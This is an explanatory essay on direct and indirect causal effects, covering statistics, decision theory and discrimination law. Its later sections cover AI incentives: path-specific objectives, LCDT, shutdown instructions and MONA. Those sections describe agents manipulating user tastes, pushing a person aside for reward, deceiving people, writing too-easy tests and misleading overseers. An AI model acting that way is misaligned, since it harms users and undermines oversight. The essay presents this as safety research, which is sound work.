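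The same applies to the twins. Their acts can differ if we allow that a machine might fail, so we need a variable for each. If we hold fixed that both machines run the code correctly, the acts always match and one variable is enough. A causal theorist who defects needs two variables, because she imagines her own act changing while her twin's stays the same. A follower of FDT can use one or two and cooperates either way. But if she rules out failures, she can't hold her twin's act fixed while her own changes, so the $999,000 no longer divides into direct and indirect parts.

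## Can any experiment tell a direct effect from an indirect one?

An effect can be real even if no experiment would reveal it. Eberhardt's two models, for instance, give the same statistics under all seven of the researcher's procedures, although the drug acts directly in only one model. The statistician Donald Rubin draws a harsher conclusion from a simpler case. In *Direct and Indirect Causal Effects via Potential Outcomes* (2004), he complains that much discussion of direct and indirect effects is imprecise. He calls the two concepts "generally ill-defined and often more deceptive than helpful", in a passage that Pearl quotes in *Principal Stratification* (2011).

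### A fertiliser that changes no yields

Rubin's main example is a mistake by Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics. In 1935, Fisher discussed farm trials in which a treatment might change how many plants establish themselves on each plot. To find its effect on yield apart from plant number, he recommended a correction that amounts to comparing treated and untreated plots with the same number of plants. Rubin, in *Dealing with Multivariate Outcomes in Studies for Causal Effects*, tries this on an imaginary trial. Chance decides which half of the plots gets a new fertiliser and which half gets the standard one. There are two kinds of plot, which we can call poor and rich:

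| | Plants, standard | Plants, new | Yield, standard | Yield, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor plots (half) | 2 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Rich plots (half) | 3 | 4 | 12 | 12 |

The new fertiliser adds one plant to every plot but doesn't change any plot's yield. If a researcher compares only the plots that end up with 3 plants, those with the new fertiliser yield 10 and those with the standard one yield 12, because the new fertiliser plots in this comparison are all poor and the standard ones are all rich. Fisher's method therefore gives the new fertiliser a direct effect of −2.

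Rubin's lecture slides, *Direct and Indirect Causal Effects*, contain a second story that fits the same data. This time the experimenter sets the number of plants herself, at random. She chooses 2 or 3 for plots with the standard fertiliser and 3 or 4 for plots with the new one. Suppose all the plots are alike. The yields are:

| | 2 plants | 3 plants | 4 plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 12 | not tried |
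| New | not tried | 10 | 12 |

Now the plots with 3 plants are comparable, and the difference of −2 between them is a real controlled direct effect. The average yield is still 11 with either fertiliser, because plots with the new one have an extra plant on average, which adds 2. (The natural direct effect is also −2 if we accept Rubin's guess that a plot with the new fertiliser and 2 plants would yield 8.)

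In both stories, the researcher records the same fertilisers, plant numbers and yields in the same proportions, so she can't tell from these records whether the fertiliser lowers yields directly. To find out, she has to know how each plot came to have its number of plants.

This is a strong argument against Fisher's correction, but a weaker one against the distinction between direct and indirect effects. The researcher could run another trial and thin the plots to the same fixed number of plants under both fertilisers. The difference of 2 would disappear in that trial if it came only from the soil. Rubin calls zero the "obvious definition" of the direct effect in the first story, but his table doesn't establish that the direct effect is zero. The new fertiliser might take 2 from each plot's yield while the extra plant adds 2 back. Thinning the plots would reveal this too.

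### People who would respond alike

Rubin gives researchers a choice. They can treat plant number as a second treatment, and state how each plot came to have its number. Or they can treat it as an outcome and use **principal stratification**, a method that he and Constantine Frangakis introduced in 2002. A principal stratum is a group whose members all have the same pair of values for the intermediate variable, one with the treatment and one without. The effect within a stratum is

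E[Y(1) − Y(0) | M(0) = m₀, M(1) = m₁]

The treatment can't change which stratum someone belongs to, so comparisons within a stratum are fair. To find a direct effect, Rubin looks at strata where the intermediate variable would have the same value with or without the treatment, since any effect there can't come from changing that variable.

He illustrates this with another trial, in which the new fertiliser raises every plot's yield by 1. In a third of the plots, the number of plants rises from 2 to 3 and the yield from 10 to 11. In another third, the number of plants stays at 3 and the yield rises from 12 to 13. In the rest, the number of plants rises from 3 to 4 and the yield from 14 to 15. The second group shows a direct effect of 1. Fisher's method gives −1, because plots with 3 plants yield 12 on average with the new fertiliser and 13 with the standard one.

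The method suits some medical questions well. An HIV vaccine that fails to prevent infection might still reduce the amount of virus in people who become infected. Comparing infected people with and without the vaccine could mislead, since the vaccine may also affect who becomes infected. Researchers can instead ask how the vaccine affects people who would become infected either way. Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in *Commentary on "Principal stratification"*, argue that some questions of this kind are of scientific interest. The method also doesn't require researchers to imagine infecting people on purpose, as a controlled direct effect would. Outside medicine, *Bayesian Causal Methods for Environmental Accountability Studies with Heterogeneous Effects* applies the method to American counties that had to reduce air pollution, grouping them by how their pollution responded.

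Pearl objects that principal stratification changes the meaning of "direct effect". Ordinarily, a direct effect is what a treatment would do if something blocked the paths through the mediator. Rubin's version is what the treatment does in people whose mediator it doesn't change, so it leaves out everyone whom the treatment affects both directly and through the mediator. On this definition, Pearl says, a grandfather's income could have a direct effect on a child's education only in families where it made no difference to the father's education.

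Principal stratification can leave out a large group of patients. In the aspirin example, if the drug never stops anyone from taking aspirin, 40% of patients take aspirin with or without the drug, 25% don't take it either way, and 35% take it only because of the drug. If the groups are otherwise alike, the drug's direct effect is 50 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second. Principal stratification gives no direct effect for the third group, although its members would also gain 20 points from the drug if they took no aspirin. A manufacturer planning a version of the drug that doesn't cause headaches would most want to know about this third group.

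Other statisticians have sided with Pearl, at least in part. Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, argue that the method is meaningful only in rare cases. Joffe (2011), in *Principal Stratification and Attribution Prohibition*, thinks the method's basic insights are important but its supporters take them too far.

Principal stratification also depends on facts that no ordinary trial can reveal. During a panel at the University of Pennsylvania's 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen said of the people who would catch HIV with or without the vaccine, "You have no idea who those individuals are." Wu and Wang (2026) illustrate the problem in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* using two groups of patients. In both groups, 40% survive without a treatment and 60% with it. In the first group, the treatment saves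 20% and harms nobody. In the second, it saves 50% and kills 30%. A randomised trial gives the same result for both, because it shows how many people survive with and without the treatment but not whether they are the same people.

### One patient, two treatments

The epidemiologist James Robins and the statistician Thomas Richardson have a similar complaint about natural effects. To observe the drug's natural direct effect on a patient, an experimenter would have to withhold the drug, record how much aspirin she takes, then go back and give her the drug with that amount of aspirin. This is possible only in the rare cases where a patient can try both treatments in turn without the first affecting the results of the second.

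A controlled direct effect doesn't have this problem, because an experimenter can randomise both the drug and aspirin. This gives four groups, and she can compare each with patients who had the same combination of drug and aspirin but chose for themselves whether to take aspirin. If the recovery rates differ, something else must influence both aspirin use and recovery.

Pearl's formula for the natural direct effect also assumes that whether a patient would take aspirin without the drug is independent of how she would fare with the drug at a given level of aspirin. Robins and Richardson call this a "cross-world" assumption because it relates what would happen to one person under two incompatible treatments. Robins and colleagues show that it can fail even when the results of the four-group experiment show no problem.

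Their example involves ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. It kills the parasite's larvae, but in some patients the dying larvae set off an immune reaction that damages the eye. One group joins a trial that assigns ivermectin at random and has a clinic to treat the reaction. Another group has no clinic, and its members decide for themselves whether to buy ivermectin from local shops. The "treatment" is being in the trial, and the mediator is taking ivermectin. The natural direct effect is the effect the clinic would have if people took ivermectin only when they would have chosen it outside the trial.

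People also differ in how willing they are to accept medical care. With invented numbers, the rates are:

| | Willing (half) | Unwilling (half) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would buy ivermectin | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Poor vision with ivermectin and clinic | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Poor vision with ivermectin, no clinic | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Poor vision without ivermectin | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A researcher who can't observe willingness would use the last column. By Pearl's formula, opening the clinic to people who buy their own ivermectin would leave 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30% with poor vision. But 80% of the buyers are willing to use the clinic, so 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14% of them would have poor vision, rather than 20%. The true overall figure is therefore 0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 40% = 27%. Without the clinic it is 35%, so the natural direct effect is −8 percentage points, whereas the formula gives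 −5.

Randomising both the clinic and ivermectin wouldn't reveal the error, because the four groups would have the rates in the last column, which the researcher already knows. Within each of the original groups, nothing influences both ivermectin use and vision. Where there is no clinic, willingness affects who takes ivermectin but not what it does to them. In the trial, willingness affects who uses the clinic, but chance determines who takes ivermectin. The two influences combine only in a calculation that takes ivermectin use from one group and its results from the other.

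A researcher who rejects the cross-world assumption can still calculate limits on the natural direct effect. In the aspirin example, the effect was 32 points with the assumption. Without it, Robins and Richardson's formula gives a range of −4 to 56 points. The effect would reach the lower limit only if, by an odd coincidence, the people who take aspirin when not given the drug were exactly those who would recover on the drug without aspirin. But even if we exclude such extremes, the figure of 32 points depends on the assumption as well as the data.

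In a 2010 exchange, *On Mediation, counterfactuals and manipulations*, Robins and Richardson asked whether researchers should accept assumptions that no randomised trial could confirm even in principle. Pearl answered that counterfactuals get their meaning from the laws of physics, not from any particular intervention. Newton, for example, could attribute the tides to the Moon without thinking about how to move it. This is a good reply to the claim that natural effects are meaningless, but it doesn't help the researcher in the ivermectin example, who has the wrong answer to a meaningful question.

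### A cigarette without nicotine

One experiment would correct her. She could open a clinic where people buy their own ivermectin and count how many end up with poor vision. They would have to decide about ivermectin before hearing of the clinic. People in this experiment get one part of what the trial offered without the other, and nobody sets the mediator.

Robins and Richardson turned this idea into a general method in 2010. They had noticed that Pearl described experiments of this kind in his own arguments for natural effects, such as the one about removing the headaches a drug causes.

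Their example is a trial that assigns some smokers to quit and records who develops high blood pressure and who later has a heart attack. A tobacco company then plans to sell cigarettes without nicotine. Let N stand for nicotine and O for everything else in a cigarette. So far, everyone has had both or neither. To predict what will happen to people who get only O, the researcher needs two conditions:

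- The other ingredients don't affect how many people develop high blood pressure.
- Among people with the same blood pressure status, nicotine doesn't affect how many have heart attacks.

The predicted rate of heart attacks is then

E[Y(n = 0, o = 1)] = Σ E(Y | smokers, m) × P(m | quitters)

where m runs over the levels of blood pressure. Suppose the trial gave these results:

| | High blood pressure | Heart attack without it | Heart attack with it |
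|---|---|---|---|
| Quitters | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Smokers | 40% | 3% | 6% |

Overall, 1.4% of quitters and 4.2% of smokers have heart attacks. People who smoke the new cigarettes should have the blood pressure of quitters but otherwise the risks of smokers, so 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 6% = 3.6% of them should have heart attacks. The direct effect of smoking is 3.6 − 1.4 = 2.2 percentage points, and the indirect effect is 4.2 − 3.6 = 0.6 points.

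Pearl's formula gives the same numbers, but a researcher can now check them by experiment. Once the new cigarettes are on sale, she can assign them at random to some smokers. If their rate of heart attacks differs from 3.6% by more than sampling error, something in her reasoning was wrong. She also never has to say what it would mean to set someone's blood pressure while changing nothing else.

Statisticians now call these **separable effects**. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) gives formulas for adding them up in two orders, as we did with natural effects. If we start with people who get only nicotine, perhaps from a patch, we expect 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.8% of them to have heart attacks. The indirect effect is then 0.4 points instead of 0.6. Each figure is relevant to a different practical decision, whereas in the aspirin example the choice of order looked like a matter of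 convention. Smokers would lower their risk by 0.6 points if they switched to the new cigarettes, and quitters would raise theirs by 0.4 points if they used a patch.

Recent work applies the idea to treatments that nobody has yet separated into components. *Encoding and inference on separable effects for sustained treatments* (2025) divides a blood-pressure treatment into a component that acts directly on the kidneys and a component that does everything else. If the second component alone would cause fewer kidney injuries, chemists have a reason to look for a drug without the direct effect on the kidneys. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) hypothetically divides chemotherapy into a component that causes severe side effects and one that affects survival, for example by killing cancer cells.

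### The parts have to exist

Nicotine-free cigarettes are easy to imagine, but in chemotherapy the same molecules may both kill cancer cells and poison healthy ones. If so, nobody could give a patient the component that kills cancer cells without the one that poisons healthy cells, and it isn't clear what the separable effects would be effects of. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* acknowledges that separable effects are well defined only if interventions on the components are.

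Some social treatments divide more easily. The paired applications in the Berkeley example vary only an applicant's stated sex. Prenatal care consists of services that a clinic could offer separately. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, divide it into help with smoking, prevention of preeclampsia (a dangerous pregnancy condition), and all other services. They use this division to reinterpret an earlier study, and attribute a 0.7% reduction in the odds of premature birth to help with smoking and a 54.3% reduction to the other services. They found no significant effect from preventing preeclampsia.

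Even real components may not work as the researcher supposes. Suppose smoking also changes people's weight, which influences both blood pressure and heart attacks. People who smoke the new cigarettes will weigh as much as quitters if only nicotine affects weight, and as much as smokers if only the other ingredients do. Robins and colleagues show that these two theories lead to different formulas for the rate of heart attacks. If both components affect weight, the researcher can't predict the rate from the existing trial, because nobody in it had one component without the other. Until someone tests the components separately, the researcher has to choose between these theories on other grounds.

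Chen and Lin raise a problem that could remain even after a successful test. The experiment with separate components can show that, on average, each affects only what it is supposed to affect, but it can't show this for every individual. *Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators are left-censored* (2026) makes the same point about an antibody treatment, where unwanted effects in different patients could cancel out. Chen and Lin prove that a separable indirect effect can then exist even though the treatment doesn't work through the mediator in anyone.

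To see how, imagine a treatment given to 1,000 patients, and an enzyme that may help it work. Nobody recovers without the treatment.

- For 500 patients, the enzyme is useless and they never recover. None of them produces it without the treatment, and 250 produce it with the treatment.
- The other 500 recover if they have both the treatment and the enzyme. Half of them always produce the enzyme and half never do, whether or not they get the treatment.

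The treatment cures 250 people, all of whom would have produced the enzyme without it, so it cures nobody by changing whether they produce the enzyme. But the treatment raises the share of patients with the enzyme from 25% to 50%, and half of the treated patients with the enzyme recover. The usual formula therefore gives an indirect effect of 0.25 × 0.50 = 12.5 percentage points, or 125 recoveries.

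Suppose a chemist divides the treatment into a component that changes enzyme production and a component that cures, and gives patients only the curative one. As expected, 250 of them produce the enzyme. But the curative component has changed which people produce it, and they are now spread evenly over the two groups. So 125 patients recover, which is the number the formula gives. Adding the first component would bring the number of recoveries back to 250.

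The 125 extra recoveries are a real effect of the first component, so a manufacturer can use the chemist's experiment to predict what each version of the product will do. But it would mislead a doctor who wanted to know how the original treatment cured her patients. To answer her question, we have to assume that the curative component doesn't change anyone's enzyme production, and that the first component affects recovery only through the enzyme. Under these assumptions, the separable effects equal the natural effects, but we are again relying on an assumption about individuals that no experiment can fully check.

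## Does a rational choice ever depend on the split?

An agent who follows any of the three decision theories needs to know how likely each option is to lead to each outcome, but not how it leads there. The expected-utility formula attaches utilities to outcomes, so two options that lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities get the same score, whatever paths they work through. Similarly, a doctor may want to know how a treatment cures her patients, but to decide whether to prescribe it she only needs to know how many it cures.

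An agent may also care how an outcome comes about, but she can include that in her description of the outcome. A runner who would hate to win by tripping her rival can treat "won by tripping" as a separate outcome with a low utility. She then ranks her options by a single total as before.

### Newcomb's payoff, path by path

Splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts can still show where the theories disagree. In one graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy influences her winnings through both her act and the forecast. We can split the effect of changing the policy from taking one box to taking both, treating the forecast as the mediator. The figures below are calculated from that graph, assuming a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and are not published results.

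| Boxes she takes | Forecast as it would be for | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| One | a one-boxer | $990,000 |
| Both | a one-boxer | $991,000 |
| One | a two-boxer | $10,000 |
| Both | a two-boxer | $11,000 |

By the definitions of natural effects, switching to two-boxing has these effects:

- **Natural direct effect:** $991,000 − $990,000 = +$1,000
- **Natural indirect effect through the forecast:** $10,000 − $990,000 = −$980,000
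- **Total effect:** $11,000 − $990,000 = −$979,000

The parts add up because the clear box adds $1,000 whether or not the million is there.

A causal decision theorist says that two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, which equals the direct part. A follower of FDT says that it is worth $979,000 less, which is the total. No path leads from the causal theorist's act to the forecast, so the $1,000 is the total effect of her act, and she has not overlooked an indirect effect. The loss of $980,000 is an effect of her policy, which she doesn't think she is changing now.

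An evidential theorist also arrives at −$979,000, without using any paths.

The causal figure doesn't always equal the direct effect. In the case without the coin, the agent must choose between Damascus and Aleppo while Death waits in the city he has predicted. If her policy changes from staying in Damascus to leaving while Death remains there, she survives, so the direct effect is +$1,000. If she stays but Death goes to Aleppo, as he would for someone who leaves, she also survives, so the indirect effect is +$1,000 too. Yet the total effect is zero, because she dies under either policy.

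For the causal theorist, leaving is worth $1,000 − $2,000p more than staying, where p is her probability that Death is in Aleppo. This difference equals the direct effect only if she is certain that Death is in Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, her opinion about the forecast did not affect the difference she calculated between her options.

Causal decision theory also counts indirect effects when the act physically changes the mediator. For the drug that leads patients to take aspirin, a causal theorist counts all 46 percentage points of its effect on recovery.

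FDT's figure can also differ from the total effect. On a graph of the twin case that shows only physical causes, the total effect of switching to defection is a gain of $1,000. FDT's figure equals the total effect only if the graph also includes the logical arrow.

### Hiding a decision from a competitor

Some choices are about which paths to leave open. Pearl describes a firm that wonders whether to conceal a decision from a competitor. Suppose the decision is to build a factory, and the competitor will cut its prices if and only if it believes that the firm is building. With invented numbers, the firm's profits in millions of dollars are:

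| | Competitor keeps its prices | Competitor cuts its prices |
|---|---|---|
| No new factory | 10 | 5 |
| New factory | 14 | 9 |

If the firm builds openly, its profit falls from 10 to 9. If it builds in secret, its profit rises to 14, so the natural direct effect of building is a gain of 4. The firm could also bluff, by announcing a factory and secretly telling its staff not to build one. That would reveal the natural indirect effect, which is a loss of 5. (A bluff could pay if the competitor would respond to the news by leaving the market.)

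The firm should build in secret, at least if secrecy costs nothing. But it can still rank its options by total profit alone: building openly yields 9, building secretly 14, bluffing 5 and doing nothing 10. The split is useful because it lets the firm predict the profits from secrecy or a bluff before trying either. Pearl accepts that a more detailed model could in theory represent such options as values of ordinary variables, though he considers this unnatural.

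### The discrimination test in law

Employers face a different kind of restriction, because the law forbids them to let certain factors, such as race, influence a choice, whatever the effect on profits. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), an American appeals court said the central question is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of another race and "everything else had remained the same" (text on FindLaw).

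The court imagined an employer who keeps white workers whose evaluations are in the top half of the staff, but keeps black workers only if they are in the top quarter. A black worker in the 60th percentile loses a job that a white worker with the same evaluation would keep. If we change the worker's race and hold the evaluation fixed, the employer's decision changes, so race has a direct effect. The court added that the employer can't make up for this by later hiring another black worker, even though that would restore the racial balance of the workforce, because the test concerns how the employer treated this worker.

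Pearl translates the court's question into a natural direct effect. Sex or race may also affect hiring through applicants' qualifications, but he says the parties in such a case are not arguing about those effects. A lawmaker might still want to know the indirect effect. Suppose a new law stops employers from finding out an applicant's sex in any way. Any remaining difference in hiring must then come through qualifications, and the natural indirect effect, estimated from data collected before the law, predicts the size of that difference.

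In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court applied a "but-for" test to Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* quotes the test's instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". We can change sex or race and keep everything else the same only if it is separate from the things we hold fixed, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that it is. Even someone who rejects their argument has to say what those things are.

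Suppose an employer fires a man for being attracted to men. If we change his sex and hold fixed that he is attracted to men, we get a heterosexual woman, whom the employer would have kept. If we instead hold fixed that he is gay, we get a lesbian, whom the employer would also have fired. Changing his sex therefore changes the outcome only in the first comparison. The Court held that Title VII prohibits discrimination based on sexual orientation, which agrees with the first comparison.

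An employer who wants to obey the law therefore needs the split to find out which ways of choosing are permitted, and can then rank those by their total effects.

### What an agent has a reason to influence

Computer scientists have used the same division to study what artificial agents have a reason to influence. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) say that an agent has a **control incentive** on a variable if its decision can change the utility it expects through that variable. More exactly, for every optimal policy, there must be a situation in which some alternative decision would have a nonzero natural indirect effect on the agent's utility through the variable.

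A graph can rule out a control incentive, because there can be one only if a path runs from the decision through the variable to the agent's utility. For example, a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test is deciding whether to put a lecture online. She may have an incentive to control attendance, because her decision affects attendance and attendance affects the results. She has no incentive to control whether students fall ill, because her decision doesn't affect that.

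Newcomb's problem shows that an agent's incentives also depend on its decision theory. An agent that sets its policy has a control incentive on the forecast because of the indirect effect of −$980,000, but an agent that sets only its act does not. MacDermott and colleagues note that earlier analyses of incentives assumed causal decision theory, and hope that mechanised graphs will extend the analysis to agents with other decision theories.

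The practical worry concerns systems such as social media feeds. If users with more predictable tastes click more, a system that learns to maximise clicks has an incentive to change users' tastes. Its designers would like to remove this incentive, but they can't reward the system for producing the right tastes because they don't know what tastes people ought to have.

### Training an agent to ignore a path

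In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose rewarding an agent only for effects that don't pass through a protected variable. They call such a variable "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to write and deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm.

Suppose a system can show a user a calm article or an angry one. With the user's present tastes, the calm article gets 5 clicks and the angry one gets 4. The angry article also makes the user's tastes more predictable, which brings 3 more clicks later. A system that maximises total clicks chooses the angry article, by 7 to 5. A path-specific objective works as follows:

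1. The designers draw a causal graph and mark the user's tastes as delicate.
2. They choose a default act, such as showing the calm article, and estimate how tastes would develop after it. Because a control incentive is defined for a single decision, they also assume a policy for the system's later choices.
3. For each possible act, they simulate the clicks it would get if tastes developed as they would after the default. Everything else responds to the act as usual.
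4. They train the system to choose the act with the highest simulated reward.
5. At the next decision, the system observes the user's actual tastes and the calculation starts again from there.

With a for the act, ā for the default and Z for the delicate variable, the objective is

E[U(a, Z(ā))] − E[U(ā)]

This is the natural direct effect of choosing a instead of ā, with Z as the mediator. This effect is 4 − 5 = −1 for the angry article and 0 for the calm one, so the system shows the calm article.

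The designers can estimate Z(ā) by simulating a default policy, by using a rule for how tastes usually change, or by freezing tastes at their present value. The estimate must not depend on the act under consideration, or the incentive comes back.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective chooses as though it were maximising its total reward in a world where its acts don't affect Z. The designers therefore use the split when they write the objective, but the agent still ranks its acts by one number. The drawback is that the agent calculates with a graph that is deliberately wrong.

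This differs from telling the agent to leave Z alone, as Farquhar and colleagues show with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay where they are, so it expects to gain nothing by pushing and goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent sees that the short way is clear and takes it.

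### When ignoring a path isn't enough

An agent that has no reason to change people's tastes may change them anyway. If the angry article got 6 clicks with the user's current tastes, the system would show it, whatever effect the article had on those tastes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate variable to be "stable", meaning that it is unlikely to be harmed unless someone is trying to influence it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives any amount of fumbling.

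Their simulation did not meet this requirement. It had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in the topics they saw. Tastes drifted less with path-specific objectives than with ordinary training, at a similar level of accuracy. But tastes drifted somewhat even when a system recommended articles at random, and they drifted faster with accurate recommendations because these showed users the same topics repeatedly.

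*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) concludes that control incentives are too narrow a test of whether a system has an incentive to influence people, because they treat such influence as an accidental side effect. It proposes a broader definition, which seems better suited to a feed, since a user whose views have become more extreme has little reason to care whether the system had an incentive to change them.

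The method also depends on the designers' graph. Suppose 2 of the 3 later clicks come from a habit of checking the app, and the designers have not counted this habit among the user's tastes. The simulated score of the angry article then rises from 4 to 6, and the system shows it again. Carey and colleagues warn that an unprotected variable can act as a "proxy" for the protected one in this way. So the designers have to decide exactly what belongs to the mediator. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that the right variables and arrows for a real training setup are often ambiguous.

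Even with the right graph, experiments can't generally measure the effect once the agent makes more than one decision. An early act may change something that affects the reward both directly and through the user's tastes, as the drug's headaches affected recovery both directly and through aspirin. Farquhar and colleagues reply that designers can calculate the effect in a simulator, where they can run the same user twice. The accuracy of the result depends on how closely the simulated user matches a real one.

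### An agent that thinks it influences nobody

We could protect everybody's decisions at once instead of asking designers to list delicate variables. Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, propose doing this with "lonely causal decision theory" (LCDT) to prevent deception. Before it evaluates an act, an LCDT agent cuts the last arrow on every path from its decision to another agent's decision, and it treats its own future decisions as another agent's. It then assumes that the others will respond to an average of the acts it might have taken, whatever it actually does.

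In one test problem, an agent scores points by matching what a person does in a series of rounds. If the agent fails every round before the last, the person will copy it in the last round, guaranteeing a match worth more than all the points it gave up. A causal decision theorist therefore fails the earlier rounds on purpose, while an LCDT agent sees no connection between its early answers and the person's later behaviour, so it tries to match every time.

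The agent also sees no useful way to influence people. It wouldn't ask someone to open a door, because it doesn't believe asking makes a difference. Shimi and Hubinger accept this and suggest using such agents mainly to imitate other systems, which doesn't require influencing anyone.

The theory also needs a graph that labels the agents. If the graph represents a person as a collection of mechanisms and labels none of them as an agent, nothing in LCDT prevents the system from deceiving her. Shimi and Hubinger hope that a system trained on human writing would learn to recognise agents by itself. It might see agents where there are none, but that would be safer than failing to recognise real ones.

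Commenters on the post raised a deeper problem. Suppose an LCDT agent can burn a person's kite, and the person thinks there is a 10% chance that it will. When the agent considers burning the kite, it must still assign a 90% chance to the person being able to fly it. It has to believe either that the fire did nothing or that the person is flying a kite that no longer exists. Almost any act with consequences changes what somebody can do later, so one commenter argued that an agent that influences no agents must influence nothing.

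Hubinger accepted that the agent's beliefs would be incoherent while it was choosing, but replied that the agent could learn from an accurate model the rest of the time. He also argued that LCDT is meant to expose harmful behavior rather than to make an agent behave well. During training, the agent has no reason to hide that it would do something harmful, so its designers can see the problem and correct it.

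This is a reasonable defence for an agent that only imitates. But the same commenter pointed out that an accurate imitation of a person may contain something that counts as an agent. The LCDT agent would then believe it couldn't affect the output of its own simulation. Hubinger called this a real concern, and the discussion ended without a solution.

### Work since then

Later researchers have mostly cut narrower sets of causal paths. *Human Control* (2023) considers an agent that should prepare for a possible shutdown instruction without trying to cause or prevent it. The agent assigns fixed probabilities to receiving and not receiving the instruction, and ignores any influence its acts have on whether the instruction comes. This is a path-specific objective with the instruction as the protected variable. It avoids part of the difficulty about tastes, because designers can define a shutdown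 instruction fairly precisely.

Another approach cuts paths according to time. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes an agent that maximises only the immediate reward for each act. An overseer adds to that reward if the act looks like a good idea in the long run. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses this as a remedy for multi-step reward hacking. For example, an agent that writes tests for a program and then writes the program might make the tests too easy. Easy tests would raise an ordinary agent's reward at the second step, but a MONA agent ignores that later reward when it chooses the tests.

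*MONA* uses the path criterion to prove that such an agent has a control incentive on the present state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not on any later state or reward. Because of the incentive on approval, the agent could still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step. The overseer has to supply the foresight, so the method works best where people can judge a plan before seeing its results.

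LCDT remains a proposal that other writers cite, for example in an April 2026 forum post about getting long-term forecasts from myopic systems. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that analysing incentives on a causal graph is descriptive, since it shows what an agent has an incentive to do only if the graph is right. The paper proposes building an incentive into a running system and measuring whether the system's behaviour changes. This test could reveal an arrow the designers left out of the graph, provided the arrow makes a difference in the situations they try.
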